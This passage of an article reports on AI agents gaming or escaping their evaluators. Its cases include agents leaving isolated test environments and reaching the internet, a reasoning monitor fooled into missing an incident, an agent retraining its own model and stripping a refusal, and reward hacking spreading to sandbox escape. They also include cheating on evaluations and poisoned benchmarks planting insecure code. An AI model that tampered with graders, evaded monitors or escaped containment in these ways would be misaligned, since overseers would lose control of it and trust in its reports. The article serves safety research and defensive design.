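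Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. This is reassuring about their motives, but a self-improvement loop selects for the same strong drive to pass the test.

Such behaviour is rare per run. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 100,000 independent runs would have a 99% chance of at least one such run. The estimate is rough, because four of the six runs repeated the same test and the search relied on an AI agent that could have missed cases. A later search of 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, found nothing else of similar severity.

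### How the companies responded

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, model alignment and incident response. One lesson in its report is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. If three controls each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if they all depend on the same software, a single flaw can raise the rate of joint failure to about one in 100.

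Cybernews reports that OpenAI also quarantined the model's weights and delayed related training. In September an agent reached the internet from another environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and the company paused its frontier reinforcement learning until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

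Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and set models to look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked its outside testers to:

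- cut off internet access by default and check this before every evaluation
- state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("do not access the internet"), because a claim such as "you have no internet access" may turn out to be false
- monitor each run as it happens
- confirm that every task has a solution.

Solvable tasks matter because agents facing an impossible one often look for a way around it. OpenAI's troubles began similarly in May, when an agent in training needed files it could not reach. A self-improvement loop can put agents in the same position if its benchmark contains broken tasks, since these will be among the last left unsolved.

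When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of the incidents, the ones that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. An agent can therefore influence an evaluator that relies on the agent's account of its work, even if the agent can't change the evaluator's code.

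### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also change the model behind an evaluator without getting past any barrier. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the security lab Irregular, describes a test in which one openly available model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into a made-up query language and initially got every held-out query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this.

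The agent retrained the shared model and installed the new version, which changed both the application and every future instance of the agent. Nobody had asked it to train anything, but it had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment tools. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had such access, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed retraining without any hint, although they completed the whole update less reliably.

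The new model had also changed in ways that a score for correct queries would not show. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular had planted six invented pieces of data in the training material. The retrained model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. In another test, the agent trained away a refusal that Irregular had built into the model.

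If an agent in a self-improvement loop shares a model with its judge, retraining that model to do the agent's task better also replaces the judge, perhaps without the agent reasoning about the judge at all. Keeping the judge's weights where the agent can't write to them would prevent this. Irregular recommends rules on whether an agent may change the model, and a separate evaluation and approval of any model it produces.

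### Models that aim at the grader

A system that never gains access to its evaluator can still learn to predict what the evaluator rewards. A "reward-seeking" model does whatever it predicts the evaluator will reward, regardless of what its users or developers want. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because such a model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the evaluator rewards the right thing.

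Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers coding style A and users who prefer style B. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style A, then

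gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give the two parties opposite preferences, because a helpful model that learns only the grader's preference may act as if users shared it. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever looks best. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one each time.

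They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. This time the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
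|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the later version's odds by about 68. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly on some than on others. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate test, an open model's gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it was trained to hack its rewards.

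The o3 results cover coding tasks and an older model without the safety training that released models receive. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that weren't, and that this distinction grew during training.

Hiding the checking code from a model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes its beliefs about the grader less accurate but doesn't stop it from acting on them. A promotion gate can't detect this behaviour, because a version that tries to pass the gate may pass as often as one that tries to do good work, even though the two will differ on work that nobody grades.

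### Why varied training may not help

The usual way to stop a system from fitting itself to one test is to use many tests. This seems to have helped Anthropic's automated researchers, but it could also favour models that work out what each grader rewards.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a small simulated policy to show how a trait can spread even though no reward depends on it. If the trait tends to occur with actions that earn reward, training strengthens both. Reasoning about the grader could spread this way.

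To see why variety matters, suppose a model trains for 200 rounds, divided equally among K kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind multiplies the odds that the model uses it by 1.2 in each round on that kind. Working out what the grader wants is less effective and multiplies its odds by only 1.05, but it helps in every round. The total growth in the odds is then

trick for one kind of task: 1.2^(200/K)

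working out what the grader wants: 1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

The trick's odds grow far faster than the general strategy's when there is only one kind of task. With 20 kinds, each trick gets only 10 rounds, so its odds grow about sixfold, while the general strategy's odds still grow 17,000-fold. The general strategy overtakes the tricks when there are four or more kinds of task.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues also predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. These predictions come from simplified mathematics. Varied training also favours honest skills that carry over between tasks, so reward-seeking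 becomes dominant only if it earns more reward than doing the work well, which depends on how many of the graders have flaws.

### From gaming a grader to attacking it

A model that learns to game its grader may also become more likely to interfere with it. In 2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* examined whether models that learn mild forms of gaming go on to tamper with their reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on overt reward hacking increased other misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable reduces the effect, but Højmark and colleagues note that this can still generalise badly.

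Later work used more realistic loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, including chances for a model to tamper with its reward or grade itself. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, break out of its sandbox and get around safety monitoring to cheat.

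Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model without this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This suggests that flawed graders contribute to the problem and that fixing them prevents some of it. Fixing them all is difficult. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

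### Poisoned benchmarks

Most self-improving agents are scored on benchmarks that somebody else wrote. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied what an attacker could do by controlling only the benchmark. Their title refers to a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) with a hidden backdoor that it reinserts whenever it compiles a clean copy of its own source code.

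Roesner and Kohno wrote programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a standard security check, which was harmless on their test servers but would be dangerous elsewhere. They let agents evolve on these tasks, then tested them three times on each of ten new tasks that gave no reason to switch the check off. HyperAgents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions. After evolving on a clean version of the benchmark, it wrote no insecure code. SICA, running on an open model, produced the same results.

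The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack at first. Its agents carried the flaw into new tasks only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote the diagnosis-step instruction that calls for general improvements, and even then with only one of the three models they tried.

They next removed the poisoned tasks and let one affected agent from each system keep evolving. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 after this further evolution:

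| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of the tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks didn't help because insecure code passes them too, so removing the flaw didn't improve the score. The security benchmark didn't help either, even though Roesner and Kohno had added a task about this check. Only tasks designed to match the original poison made a large difference, and only HyperAgents deleted the harmful instruction completely. A developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted could not have written those tasks.

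Automatic review didn't stop the attack either. SICA has three language models review each proposed change, and they let the insecure instructions through. When Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer, told to veto security problems, it approved the change in the first generation on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. It objected in the next generation, after which all the agent's solutions to the new tasks were safe.

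Roesner and Kohno's main lesson for designers is to keep some requirements independent of the benchmark score. A system could run its own trusted security tests alongside any outside benchmark, and software could enforce a security veto regardless of the score. Designers can also ask for general improvements, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and scan both the benchmark and the evolved agents with ordinary security tools. Roesner and Kohno have not tested whether the attack would work if the poisoned tasks were a small part of a large benchmark, where they would be harder to spot.

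They also found a leak by accident. HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine had both left the hidden tests and model solutions of Polyglot-style tasks where an agent could find them, and Sonnet 4.5 did. The older models in the original coding experiments may never have exploited the leak. A barrier that seems sound with one model may therefore fail when developers switch to a better one.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

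In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, the security startup Gray Swan found that cheating did not simply increase with capability. Among the strongest public models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, in 62.8%.

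But developers also trained the models differently, so the figures don't isolate the effect of capability. Other tests have caught strong models cheating more often. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Højmark and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the strongest models, than in any other public model it had tested.

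The low rates are good evidence that training can reduce cheating in strong models, but weaker evidence that an evaluator is safe from them. Even a rate of 0.8% makes at least one attempt likely in a long search, and a stronger model is more likely to succeed when it tries. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

### The case for trusting outside evaluation

People who rely on outside evaluators can point out that most of these failures had ordinary causes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. When it reviewed recent runs inside its own sandboxes, it found that no model had broken through to outside resources, although models had used several misconfigurations. A self-improvement loop that fixes bugs or solves maths problems usually needs no internet access, so it should be easier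 to isolate than a cybersecurity exercise.

OpenAI's July incident is the best evidence against this view, because the agents found a flaw that nobody knew about. Companies could learn from one such case. But if agents repeatedly escaped from sandboxes that had no outside connection and that independent experts had tested first, that would show that better engineering isn't keeping up.

Another argument is that newer models behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse. The argument would be much weaker if successive models from one developer cheated more on the same tests, or if models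 cheated more when they had less reason to suspect a test.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seeking models are easier to defend against than "schemers", models that secretly pursue a long-term plan for control. A model that cares only about the reward for its current actions generally shares no goal with other copies, and many of these models would settle for something easy to provide. Redwood Research still expects them to pose an enormous risk once they are far beyond human ability.

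This argument is weaker if separate copies cooperate anyway. None of Anthropic's incidents involved more than one instance of Claude. In OpenAI's incidents, however, agents working on different evaluations shared information and tools through a channel nobody had intended for this, because sharing helped each agent with its own task.
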